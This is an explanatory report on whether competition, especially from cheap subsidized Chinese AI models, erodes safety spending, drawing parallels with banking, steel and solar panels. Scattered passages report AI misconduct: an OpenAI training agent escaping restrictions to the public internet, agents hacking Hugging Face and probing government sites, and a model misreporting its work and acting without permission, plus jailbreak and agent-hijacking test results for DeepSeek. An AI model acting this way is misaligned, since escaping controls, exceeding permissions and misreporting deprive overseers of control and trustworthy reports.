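### Bank competition and risk

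Banks are a closer parallel for harm to outsiders. Insured depositors have little reason to care how risky their bank is, because the insurer pays them if the bank fails. The main restraints on the bank are regulation and the value of its own future profits, which economists call its charter value.

Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, tested whether competition had reduced American banks' charter values and so led them to take more risk. The sample in an earlier version, Keeley (1988), was 85 large bank holding companies between 1970 and 1986. Keeley found that banks with lower charter values made riskier investments and held less capital to absorb losses. A developer with large future profits would likewise have more to lose from a disaster that shut it down, even if its customers did not care about the victims. But those profits would give it no reason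 to prevent harm that nobody would trace back to it.

A later paper, *The Theory of Bank Risk Taking and Competition Revisited* (Boyd and de Nicoló, 2005), described the evidence on competition and bank risk as "mixed" and showed that less competition can increase risk. A bank with few rivals charges higher interest, and its borrowers may then take bigger risks to pay it. Something similar could happen in AI if customers paid so much for a model that they stopped checking its output to save money.

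*Competition and Risk Taking in Banking* presents a model in which banks may respond to competition by making safer loans, because thinner margins leave them closer to failure. They still fail more often, because the lost margin outweighs the extra care. Similarly, an AI developer could become more cautious in a price war and still be more likely to go out of business.

Beck, De Jonghe and Schepens (2011), in *Bank competition and stability*, found that the effect of competition on banks' risk-taking varied widely between countries and was stronger where the law placed tighter limits on what banks could do. Keeley's result for American banks may therefore not hold elsewhere, and it can only be a rough guide to AI developers.

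## What developers have done as cheap models spread

In theory, cheap rivals could make developers either more or less careful. Developers' actions since early 2025 are a better guide to their effect, although outsiders can see only some of those actions.

The most direct evidence would be how many staff and how much computing power a developer devoted to safety before and after cheap rivals appeared, but developers publish very little of this. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggested that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, which would give outsiders something to check. Testing time is also mostly private and tends to become known through leaks. Safety policies are public, but the promises in them don't show how much a company spends on safety.

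Delayed and cancelled releases become public when the company announces them. A company has good reason to announce a delay that makes it look careful, but none to disclose that it skipped a week of tests. The public evidence therefore probably makes developers look more cautious than they are.

### The price cuts of August 2026

*China's AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices* (Liu, 2026) reported at the end of August that OpenAI would cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and GPT-5.6 Terra by 20%. Anthropic had dropped a plan to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5, which cost $10 per million output tokens, more than twice as much as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. One Los Angeles entrepreneur found GLM-5.2 as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work.

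Liu attributes the lower prices to Chinese competition, which is plausible for a mid-priced model like Sonnet 5. But OpenAI also competes with Anthropic and Google, and costs were falling across the industry. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by 80% in about seven and a half months, so OpenAI may have made even the larger cut without reducing its margin.

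As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did not reduce its safety work to fund its price cuts. In the same month, it introduced a monitoring system that adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that OpenAI would not bill customers for the monitoring.

OpenAI also had no shortage of customers for its best model. In September it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan because heavy use of the new Astra model was straining its computing capacity, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). For a company in that position, chips limit safety work more than sales do, and competition from a cheap rival does not reduce its supply of chips.

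### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Some developers' safety policies contain a competitor clause, which makes the developer's safeguards depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's clause has the longest history.

In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the safeguards in place in time. Williams and Freund noted that the policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

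The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would then also press the US government to regulate. Cheap Chinese models probably did not cause this change, because it came three months before DeepSeek's R1 made them widely known.

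Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. It divided the old requirements into measures Anthropic would take regardless of what its rivals did and measures it recommended for the whole industry, such as protecting models from theft by hostile states.

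Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. It did not cite price or lost revenue as a reason.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, before Moonshot released Kimi K3, argues that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic said this situation had "not yet arisen" but was likely enough that the company rewrote its policy in anticipation.

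The current policy has commitments for three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace or greatly speed up large teams of top researchers in fields where fast progress might threaten international security.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | Delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
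| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a close rival with weak safeguards, which is what many people fear a state-backed developer would be. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations too, but did not commit to it.

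The first commitment does not depend on what rivals charge. Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model and knows that every competitor is at least a year behind. It must delay until it can make the safety argument, even if a competitor gives its models away. The commitment does not apply if a competitor is only a month behind, or if Anthropic cannot tell how close its competitors are, because it requires clear evidence of a lead. State support for a rival therefore weakens this commitment only if it brings the rival closer to the frontier or makes the rival's progress harder to see.

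### Was the rewrite a retreat?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that version 3.0 broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund also worried that Anthropic had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and they doubted that admitting high risk in a report would have the same effect. They added that other companies might use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

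Even so, Williams and Freund mildly favored the change. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old exception meant it did not have to. Honoring the promise would have made Anthropic fall behind and, in its own view, lose its ability to do safety research. Keeping the promise but using the exception would have given it an incentive to understate how much risk its models added. They preferred an open admission that the promise was unrealistic. They also welcomed the new reports in which Anthropic has to assess the overall risk from its models, though it still largely grades its own work.

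Both sides have a point, but they are mostly arguing about future safeguards. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. The rewrite is good evidence that fear of competitors can weaken a safety promise, but it is not evidence that Anthropic spent less on safety.

### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model rated High before releasing it. A model rated Critical also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

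OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reported that the company may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". OpenAI promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly and to keep its safeguards "more protective". The framework was still in use in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its legal obligations.

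Google DeepMind's clause is broader than OpenAI's. Under its Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025, whether the company adopts the safeguards it describes may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The clause can apply even if no one has made a dangerous release, and unlike OpenAI's, it does not commit the company to a public announcement.

OpenAI's clause permits weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, while Anthropic's current commitments mostly call for stronger ones when rivals are careful or far behind. Neither company's clause mentions price. A rival's model would have to be dangerous to trigger OpenAI's clause, whether it was cheap and open-weight or expensive and closed.

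### OpenAI's pauses and the cancelled model

In August 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to follow its framework even though doing so was expensive. A month earlier, the public had learned that OpenAI's AI agents had hacked Hugging Face. On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, a different, unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework committed OpenAI to pause development at that level, and the company had never before paused over safety.

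OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It also moved risky work into more isolated computing environments, at "great cost" and with delays to research. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

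The August pause kept Astra off the market only briefly. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company had launched the model with stronger safeguards by September 11.

On September 20, an agent in training got past OpenAI's restrictions and reached the public internet. OpenAI stopped that training run. It then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and their use with tools, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The pause lasted until October 1. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported that OpenAI expected to pause again as AI developed.

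Three days before the end of October, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for that month. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the cancellation may have cost it only about a month of sales from a new top model and some of the money it had spent on GPT-6.1.

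OpenAI also made lasting changes. In November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* described a review that models must pass before moving from research to staff use and again before release, and acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing releases. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document the safety of a frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations would examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company.

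OpenAI slowed down even though Chinese models were cheaper and better than ever in the summer of 2026. This is hard to reconcile with a simple account in which cheap models make American developers cut safety.

OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra is limited evidence of concern for outsiders. Customers also dislike a model that misreports its own work, so OpenAI had a commercial motive to cancel it. The training pauses are better evidence, but OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then. Siddiqui described employee resignations and public warnings from former researchers, and Condon described lawmakers' demands that AI companies slow down.

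The incidents also suggest that OpenAI's safety work had fallen behind its models. Before August, its monitoring did not cover every training run in which a model used tools. The pauses may show that OpenAI will accept delays for the sake of safety, or they may be late repairs by a company that had been moving too fast. Neither explanation involves cheap Chinese models. Anthropic faced the same cheap rivals, and The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down.

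### The safety record of the cheap developers

The safeguards on cheap models matter because customers who switch to these models lose whatever protection the American models had. Weak safeguards in free models also make American developers' safeguards less worthwhile.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from their task. Gaps this large are strong evidence that those DeepSeek models had weaker safeguards, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American AI. They are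 much weaker evidence about the safeguards of DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3, which came out in 2026.

DeepSeek's own account was more favorable. In a *Nature* paper the same month, its researchers rated R1's safety as moderate, about the same as that of an OpenAI model from May 2024, and much better when a separate filter checked requests and answers. But a company that runs R1 on its own machines can leave out the filter. People with a model's weights can also retrain it to weaken its built-in safeguards, which applies equally to American and Chinese open-weight models.

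The Chinese developers have also published less about how they would handle extreme risks. Williams and Freund counted eleven companies that had followed Anthropic with a similar safety framework. METR, which evaluates AI models, kept a list of such companies in 2025, and none was Chinese. However, Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, published a detailed framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025, and 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed general safety commitments in December 2024.

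State support does not seem to explain why some developers are more careful than others. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded eight developers on safety in December 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. Among the Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Z.ai got a D, and Alibaba got a D−. But Meta and xAI, American companies with plenty of private money, also got a D.

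### Cheap rivals or capable ones?

American developers who explain why it is hard to slow down alone mostly cite rivals at the frontier. Anthropic's policy refers to "other frontier AI developers" and does not single out any country. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in September 2026 that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. He also said that month that the industry needed to put egos and competition aside, according to *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026).

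In late November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for shared safety standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they said the company's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a lab that holds back alone can lose ground. That argument does not depend on price differences between models.

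In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's policy chief, Lehane (2026), wrote that most open models compete "not at the frontier, but on cost, control, and latency", and that safety rules should apply only to the few labs with the most capable systems. If OpenAI believed cheap open models were making safety unaffordable, it would have good reason to want the rules to cover them too. However, OpenAI publishes open models itself, and Lehane expected open models to increasingly approach today's frontier.

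Politicians do cite China as a reason to race. Condon quoted President Trump as saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was leading China by a lot and intended to stay ahead. This argument concerns China's capabilities rather than its prices.

The best evidence that developers have shortened testing also suggests that the pressure to do so came from outside China. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time testers get to check new models from months to days. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure, and the rivals the newspaper named were Google, Meta and xAI.

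The clearest case of a developer speeding up because of a cheap Chinese model came in January 2025. After DeepSeek released R1, Altman praised what it could do for the price and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. It is unclear how much OpenAI was reacting to R1's price and how much to its capability, which was close to that of OpenAI's best public model. Altman had already promised OpenAI's next release, o3-mini, for around the end of that month, so R1 may have had little effect on release dates. He did not say OpenAI would do less testing.

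A better test came that summer, when OpenAI was preparing gpt-oss, an open-weight model whose main competitors were free Chinese models. In July, Altman postponed the release for more safety tests, and the model came out in August. The delay is evidence against the idea that cheap competition makes developers cut testing.

Free rival models did influence OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI's researchers had trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity and compared them with other models. They found that gpt-oss would add little to what existing open-weight models could already do, and said that this contributed to the decision. The free models therefore made it easier to conclude that the release was acceptable, although they did not stop OpenAI from testing. They would have had this effect at any price and with any source of funding, as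 long as people could download them.

The table grades each event twice, because good evidence that safety weakened may be no evidence that cheap Chinese models were the reason.

| Event | Evidence that safety weakened | Evidence that cheap Chinese models were a cause |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI brings releases forward, January 2025 | Weak: no sign of less testing | Strong: Altman was responding to DeepSeek |
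| OpenAI shortens safety tests, reported April 2025 | Strong: several insiders described it | None: the report named American rivals |
| OpenAI adds its competitor clause, April 2025 | Weak: the clause permits weaker safeguards but does not require them | Weak: it came three months after R1 |
| OpenAI releases gpt-oss, August 2025 | Weak: OpenAI delayed the model to test it, but judged its risk against that of existing models | Strong: existing open-weight models contributed to the decision |
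| Anthropic drops its promise to pause, February 2026 | Strong for future commitments; none for existing safeguards | None: Anthropic gave other reasons |
| OpenAI cuts prices and Anthropic drops a price rise, August 2026 | None | Weak: other rivals and falling costs could also explain it |
| OpenAI pauses training twice and cancels a model, August and September 2026 | None: OpenAI added safeguards, though the incidents exposed earlier gaps | None |

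## Steel and solar panels: what subsidized exports did to rivals

American AI developers have competed with cheap Chinese models for about two years. Makers of steel and solar panels have competed with subsidized Chinese producers for much longer, so the effects are easier to see. For each industry, an assessor can ask how large the subsidy was, what happened to prices, what rivals cut, and what the remedies did.

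### The steel surplus

The OECD (2026), an organization of mostly rich countries, estimated in its *Steel Outlook* that the world could make 2,445 million tonnes of steel in 2025 but used only 1,805 million. It counts the whole difference, 640 million tonnes, as excess capacity. That overstates the surplus, because no industry runs every plant at full capacity all year. Large American sheet mills, which are protected by tariffs, ran at about 85% of capacity in 2025. If 85% is normal, the surplus is about 270 million tonnes, which is still twice what China exported.

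The surplus is growing faster than the OECD expected in the spring, when it forecast a slight rise in demand for 2026. Silva (2026) reported in *Global steel excess capacity could exceed 700 million tonnes* that demand instead fell by 1.6% in the first half of the year, while capacity grew by more than in any year since 2013.

The OECD compared steel subsidies by adding up grants, tax concessions and loans at below-market rates. In 2024 the median Chinese steel company received 15 times as much, relative to its assets, as the median company elsewhere. The ratio does not show how large the subsidies were. For example, if the median company elsewhere received 0.1% of its assets, the Chinese one would have received 1.5%. The comparison also leaves out cheap energy and land and overpriced share purchases, so the true gap could be wider.

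As in AI, local governments provide much of the support. The OECD found 59 provincial and city programmes for steel in 2025, but only 22 disclosed any amounts. In Hebei province, banks lent 15.8 billion yuan to eleven steel companies and one of their customers, at interest rates 0.05 to 1.5 percentage points below those on comparable loans. The subsidy is the interest saved, about 8 million to 240 million yuan a year. Yunhe, a county in Zhejiang province, pays steelmakers up to 2.3% of their annual sales, plus a bonus for each tonne above a target. These payments distort the market more than a fixed grant, because a mill must make and sell more steel to collect more.

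China's steel exports reflect weak demand at home as well as subsidies. Chinese steelmaking capacity fell by 1% between 2021 and 2025, but domestic demand fell by more, dropping 6.9% in 2025 alone as the property slump continued. China made 961 million tonnes of steel that year, used 831 million and exported a record 131 million. Subsidies probably mattered most by keeping mills open that would otherwise have closed. The OECD's company data fit that explanation, since heavily subsidized steelmakers gained market share even when they were less profitable, less efficient and deeper in debt than their rivals.

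Chinese exporters sold the extra steel partly by cutting prices, so the value of their exports grew much less than the tonnage. In January 2026, hot-rolled coil, a basic sheet product, cost more than twice as much in the United States as in China and about 50% more in the European Union. Import barriers account for some of these price gaps, so the gaps do not measure how far below their costs Chinese mills were selling.

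China began requiring export permits for steel in January 2026, but they have made little difference to total exports. According to ПРАЙМ's *Китай в январе-ноябре сократил экспорт стали на 1,4%* (2026), exports from January to November were 1.4% lower than a year earlier.

### What steelmakers elsewhere cut

Steelmakers in other countries have lost export sales, though not all of them to China. The table gives the OECD's figures in million tonnes.

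| Exporter | 2019 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 62.7 | 131.2 | +68.5 |
| Southeast Asia | 9.5 | 20.8 | +11.3 |
| Japan and South Korea | 63.1 | 57.8 | −5.3 |
| European Union and United Kingdom | 37.1 | 22.8 | −14.3 |
| Ukraine | 15.6 | 3.3 | −12.3 |
| Russia | 29.5 | 4.5 | −25.0 |

Exports from Europe as a whole fell by more than half. Russia and Ukraine account for nearly two-thirds of that fall, and war and sanctions explain their losses better than Chinese competition does. The decline in the EU and Britain is more plausibly due to Chinese competition, although high energy prices and weak demand also contributed.

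Profits at steelmakers in OECD countries were weak in 2024 and still falling. Their total capacity shrank by 0.4% between 2021 and 2025, but Britain lost 40% of its capacity and Japan lost 7%. The OECD's *Surging excess capacity threatens steel market stability, employment and decarbonisation plans* (2025) reports 113,000 job losses between 2013 and 2021 in a group of major steel-producing countries. Some of those jobs would have gone anyway as mills became more automated.

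Steelmakers' spending to reduce emissions is a useful parallel to AI developers' spending on safeguards against misuse, because most of the benefit goes to people who don't buy the product. Haas (2026) reported in *OECD: Global steel excess capacity to reach 721 million mt by 2027* that by mid-2025 companies had suspended or postponed low-emission projects with a capacity of 15.5 million tonnes, which the OECD put at 19% of all the low-emission capacity due by 2027. The OECD blamed overcapacity, high energy prices and uncertainty about regulation, but did not separate their effects. The delays show that steelmakers under pressure put off this kind of spending, but not how much of the pressure came from subsidized rivals.

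Closures can also reduce emissions. Britain lost jobs and capacity when Tata Steel shut its last blast furnace at Port Talbot in Wales in 2024. But the company is building an electric furnace there with £500 million of public money. Haas reported that steelmakers worldwide plan to retire about 26 million tonnes of blast-furnace capacity between 2025 and 2027, but that only 27% of the closures come with an electric furnace at the same site. Companies plan to open 62 million tonnes of new blast-furnace capacity over the same period, mostly in China and India.

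Government policy can keep such spending going when prices are low. *Stronger carbon pricing, subsidies, demand signals put Germany ahead* (Haas, 2026) describes research by Soyoung Oh of Tufts University comparing Germany with South Korea. The two countries have similar technology, but Germany has more low-emission steel projects, which Oh attributed to a higher carbon price, more public funding and clearer signs of future demand. But public money was not always enough. In 2025 the steelmaker ArcelorMittal dropped its plans for two German sites despite a government offer of €1.3 billion.

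### Import competition and factory injuries

Workplace safety offers a more direct test of whether cheap imports make rivals less careful. The best evidence covers all of American manufacturing, not just steel. McManus and Schaur (2014), in *The Effects of Import Competition on Worker Health*, started from the idea that a company pays for most accidents later, and only if it is still in business. Suppose an accident today would cost a plant $100,000 next year in higher insurance premiums and lost output. A plant with a 5% chance of closing before then expects to pay $95,000, while one with a 40% chance expects to pay $60,000. The second plant has less reason to prevent the accident, and to stay open it may also push its workers harder.

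McManus and Schaur tested this using injury records from individual plants and the growth of Chinese imports between 1996 and 2007. Over five years, the average increase in imports added about 13 percentage points to the growth of injury rates at the smallest tenth of plants, or roughly one more injury a year for every 100 workers. It added about 10 points at the median plant, and they found no clear effect at the largest plants. A second method, based on a permanent cut in American tariffs on Chinese goods in 2001, gave a smaller effect of 6 points at the smallest plants.

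Lai, Lu and Ng (2022), in *Import Competition and Workplace Safety in the U.S. Manufacturing Sector*, seem to have found the opposite. They compared whole industries between 1992 and 2011, and those with more Chinese competition had lower injury rates. They attribute this to dangerous jobs disappearing faster than safe ones, so both studies can be right. For example, an industry might have 100 dangerous jobs, where 10 in 100 workers are injured each year, and 100 safe jobs, where 2 in 100 are, for an average of 6 in 100. If imports eliminate 60 of the dangerous jobs and pressure raises the injury rate in the other 40 to 12 in 100, the industry's average still falls to about 4.9 in 100.

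Much of the dangerous work presumably moved to China, where injuries do not appear in American statistics. Something similar could happen in AI. If the customers with the most harmful requests switched to a free model without safeguards, American developers would record less misuse of their own models, even if total misuse rose.

Two further studies support the idea that a company's finances affect its workers' safety. Mao and colleagues, as summarized by Temple University (2025), proposed that Chinese competition cuts manufacturers' profits and leads them to spend less on safety equipment and training. The effect was weaker at companies whose products differed more from their rivals', which suggests that a distinctive product offers some protection. *Can Exports Be Pain Relievers?* (Li and Liang, 2022) studied the reverse case, in which foreign countries opened their markets to American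 goods, and found that an extra $1,000 of exports per worker reduced injury rates by 0.7%.

The plants that became more dangerous were mostly small, as were the airlines whose accident rates rose when their profits fell. OpenAI and Anthropic are in less danger of closing than a small factory, so this evidence gives more reason to worry about mid-priced developers. However, developers may cut safeguards for outsiders more readily than factories cut protection for their own staff, because an injured worker costs the employer money, while harm to a stranger often costs an AI developer nothing.

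### Where the steel went after the duties

By 2025, governments had 395 anti-dumping and countervailing measures in place on steel, 113 of them against China. These duties usually keep out the named product from the named country, but they are much less effective against overcapacity, because producers still try to sell the steel elsewhere.

Exporters can evade trade barriers by sending steel through another country. The OECD examined more than 260 combinations of products and countries after its members acted against Chinese steel in 2023 and 2024. Imports of the targeted products from China fell. But in 88 cases China then exported more of the same product to Southeast Asia, and in 51 of those cases Southeast Asia exported more of it to OECD countries. Evasion would produce this pattern, although Southeast Asian mills were also expanding and may have made some of that steel themselves.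 China's exports of half-finished steel to the region also rose by 300% in 2025, which would give local mills plenty of Chinese material to roll and sell as their own.

Exporters can also avoid duties by altering the product or selling to countries with fewer trade barriers. Steel comes in about 3,500 grades, and a small change in width or chemistry may take a product outside the scope of a duty. Silva (2026) reported in *OECD: Latin America's steel imports surge 47 percent* that producers in the region's six main steelmaking countries were under growing pressure. Brazil and Mexico had already raised tariffs on some steel products in early 2026, which pushes the steel towards countries that have not.

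Governments have responded with barriers on nearly all steel from nearly all countries. The United States doubled its tariff to 50% in June 2025. The EU agreed to cut its import quotas by about 47% from July 2026 and to charge 50% on anything above them. Broad tariffs are harder to avoid, and American steel output rose by 3.1% in 2025. But they also hurt producers that did not contribute to the surplus. Mexico's output fell by about 6% the same year, partly because its mills lost sales in the United States.

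Steel users pay for this protection. The US International Trade Commission estimated that the 2018 American tariffs, 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium, cut imports of the affected steel by 24% and raised steel prices by about 2.4%. It also estimated that they reduced output in industries that use the two metals by an average of $3.4 billion a year, more than the metal producers gained. The current tariffs are higher and cover more countries, so they probably cost users more.

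### How solar panels became cheap

Chinese support for solar panels also began locally. IGCC's *How solar developed from the bottom up in China* describes how city and provincial governments built an export industry before 2009. Its customers depended on subsidies too, because European governments paid people generously to install panels. When those governments cut their payments after the financial crisis, China's central government created a domestic market to save the manufacturers.

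In 2012, the US Commerce Department investigated two of the largest Chinese solar panel makers, Suntech and Trina, and put their subsidies at about 15% and 16% of the value of their sales. That is a substantial advantage, but far too small to explain the 91% fall in the world price of solar panels between 2004 and 2019 reported in *Ray of Hope?* (Banares-Sanchez, Burgess and colleagues, 2025).

Prices had been falling long before that. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt of capacity in the mid-1970s and about $5 in the mid-2000s, in today's money. China's first city-level solar subsidy came in 2007, so the question is how much the subsidies added to an existing trend.

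Banares-Sanchez and colleagues read Chinese regulations and identified 78 city-level solar subsidies. By 2020, 43 of the country's 358 city regions had adopted at least one. The researchers compared those regions with a mix of cities that never had a solar subsidy, weighted so that both groups had followed the same trend beforehand. After a city introduced a subsidy, its solar companies filed about 64% more patents, or 21.5 a year instead of 13.1. The increase lasted at least 13 years and was about as large when the researchers gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited.

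Patents more than doubled in cities that paid companies to produce solar panels, and rose even more in cities that also paid for research. But subsidies for installing panels had no clear effect on local patents, revenue or the number of companies, perhaps because customers could buy panels made elsewhere. If AI works the same way, a city that gives developers computing vouchers will do more for its own AI industry than one that helps customers pay for models.

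A subsidy in one city can take business from another, so the researchers also modeled the whole country. In their model, the local subsidies account for about half of the fall in solar prices. Each dollar of subsidy brought Chinese citizens an estimated $1.65 in benefits, or about twice that if the value of lower carbon emissions is included. These estimates exclude foreign manufacturers' losses and foreign customers' gains.

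Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) divided up the fall in panel costs differently. They found that research was the most important cause between 1980 and 2012, and that economies of scale became nearly as important after 2001. This is compatible with the Chinese study, because a city that pays for a new production line helps a factory grow, and the larger factory then makes each panel more cheaply. Subsidy, scale and learning are parts of one process, so it makes little sense to add up their shares as though they were separate.

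### The manufacturers that failed

Western manufacturers could not keep up with the fall in prices. Two American companies, Evergreen Solar and Solyndra, filed for bankruptcy in 2011. Germany's Q-Cells, once the world's largest maker of solar cells, followed in 2012. Subsidized Chinese competition was not always the main reason. Solyndra, which had a $535 million loan guarantee from the US government, had designed its panels to avoid silicon when silicon was expensive, and the price of silicon then collapsed. Chinese support did not guarantee survival either, and Suntech's main subsidiary became insolvent in 2013.

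First Solar, an American company, survived with panels that use a thin film instead of silicon wafers. But Hart, in a 2020 report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank in Washington, argued that cheap Chinese panels had driven out many other companies with new ideas and left the industry dependent on one technology. Global solar patenting fell after about 2011, which supports this view. The surge in Chinese patents counts against it, although many were for cheaper ways to make the same kind of panel. The subsidies may have made the existing technology much better while also making it harder for alternatives to find investors.

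The second effect could matter more for AI safety. A research approach that makes models safer but more expensive would struggle to compete with a cheap, familiar design, as some unusual solar technologies did.

### Duties and minimum prices for solar panels

In 2012 the United States imposed countervailing duties on Chinese solar cells, along with anti-dumping duties of 18% to 250%. The duties did not cover panels that Chinese factories assembled from foreign cells, so the factories bought cells from Taiwan. A second set of duties closed that route in early 2015. Production for the American market then moved to Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Cambodia, often in Chinese-owned factories, and in 2025 the United States imposed duties on solar imports from those four countries too.

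Trade protection for some American solar companies hurt others. China retaliated with duties of up to 57% on American polysilicon, the raw material for most solar cells, and the American producer Hemlock abandoned a new plant in Tennessee that had cost about $1.2 billion.

Using a model of the American home solar market that included both manufacturers and installers, Houde and Wang (2022) estimated that demand would have been about 17% higher without the first two rounds of duties. An effect of that size is plausible because many households install solar panels only if they expect to save money, and a 30% duty on panels that make up a third of a rooftop system's cost adds 10% to the bill.

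Many more Americans install solar panels than make them, so the effect on jobs also depends on installation. In 2019 the Solar Energy Industries Association, a trade group, estimated that a further tariff introduced in 2018 would reduce employment by 62,000 jobs by the end of 2021. Most of its members benefit from cheap panels, so its estimate is probably high. But a tariff would have to create a very large number of factory jobs to offset even a modest fall in installation.

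Europe chose a minimum price instead. From August 2013, Chinese companies that agreed to charge at least €0.56 per watt could sell a limited volume in the EU without paying duties. The others paid duties averaging about 48%. If a company would otherwise have charged €0.45, the minimum price makes the European customer pay €0.11 more per watt, and the Chinese seller keeps that money, whereas a duty would go to a European government.

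The German company SolarWorld had led the campaign for protection in both the US and the EU. It still filed for insolvency in 2017, when the American duties and the European minimum price were both in force, and again in 2018. The EU let its measures expire that September. New solar installations in the EU roughly doubled the following year, though panels had also become cheaper and governments were trying to meet renewable energy targets for 2020.

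### China's own losses

The price war eventually hurt Chinese manufacturers as well. By 2024 the world's factories could make about twice as many panels as customers were installing, and most of those factories were in China. Longi, one of the largest makers, lost 8.6 billion yuan that year. Reuters calculated that five leading companies had cut their combined workforce by nearly a third.

In 2025 the Chinese government stepped up a campaign against what it calls "involution", competition so intense that nobody profits. Officials summoned solar companies and told them to stop selling below cost, and polysilicon makers discussed a joint fund to buy up and close surplus plants. The campaign also covers steel, but the OECD noted that local governments kept rewarding mills for higher output. A city that closes a factory loses jobs and tax revenue, while most of the benefit goes to factories in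 other cities.

These losses complicate the idea of a plan to destroy foreign rivals and then raise prices. Most Western manufacturers left the market, but prices kept falling because Chinese companies still competed with each other. Customers faced a different risk, because they came to depend on one country for most of their panels.

The subsidies that injured foreign solar manufacturers also gave the world cheap, clean power. VoxChina's *Ray of Hope?*, by the team behind the city study, argues that the most tangible legacy of China's policy is solar panels cheap enough for the world to use, whatever it did to manufacturers elsewhere. Cheap steel exports also helped builders and carmakers, but people outside those industries saw no comparable benefit, because the subsidies kept highly polluting mills open.

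### What carries over to AI models

AI shares some of the conditions that led to overcapacity in steel and solar panels. Chinese local governments have backed many similar developers, officials want results before they move to their next post, and a price war at home gives companies a reason to look for customers abroad. In AI, the surplus can take the form of idle computing power rather than unsold goods. An owner of idle chips will accept any price that covers the electricity, much as a steel mill will sell cheaply to keep its furnace running. But chips were not generally idle in 2026, when DeepSeek raised its prices and its reseller blamed a shortage of capacity.

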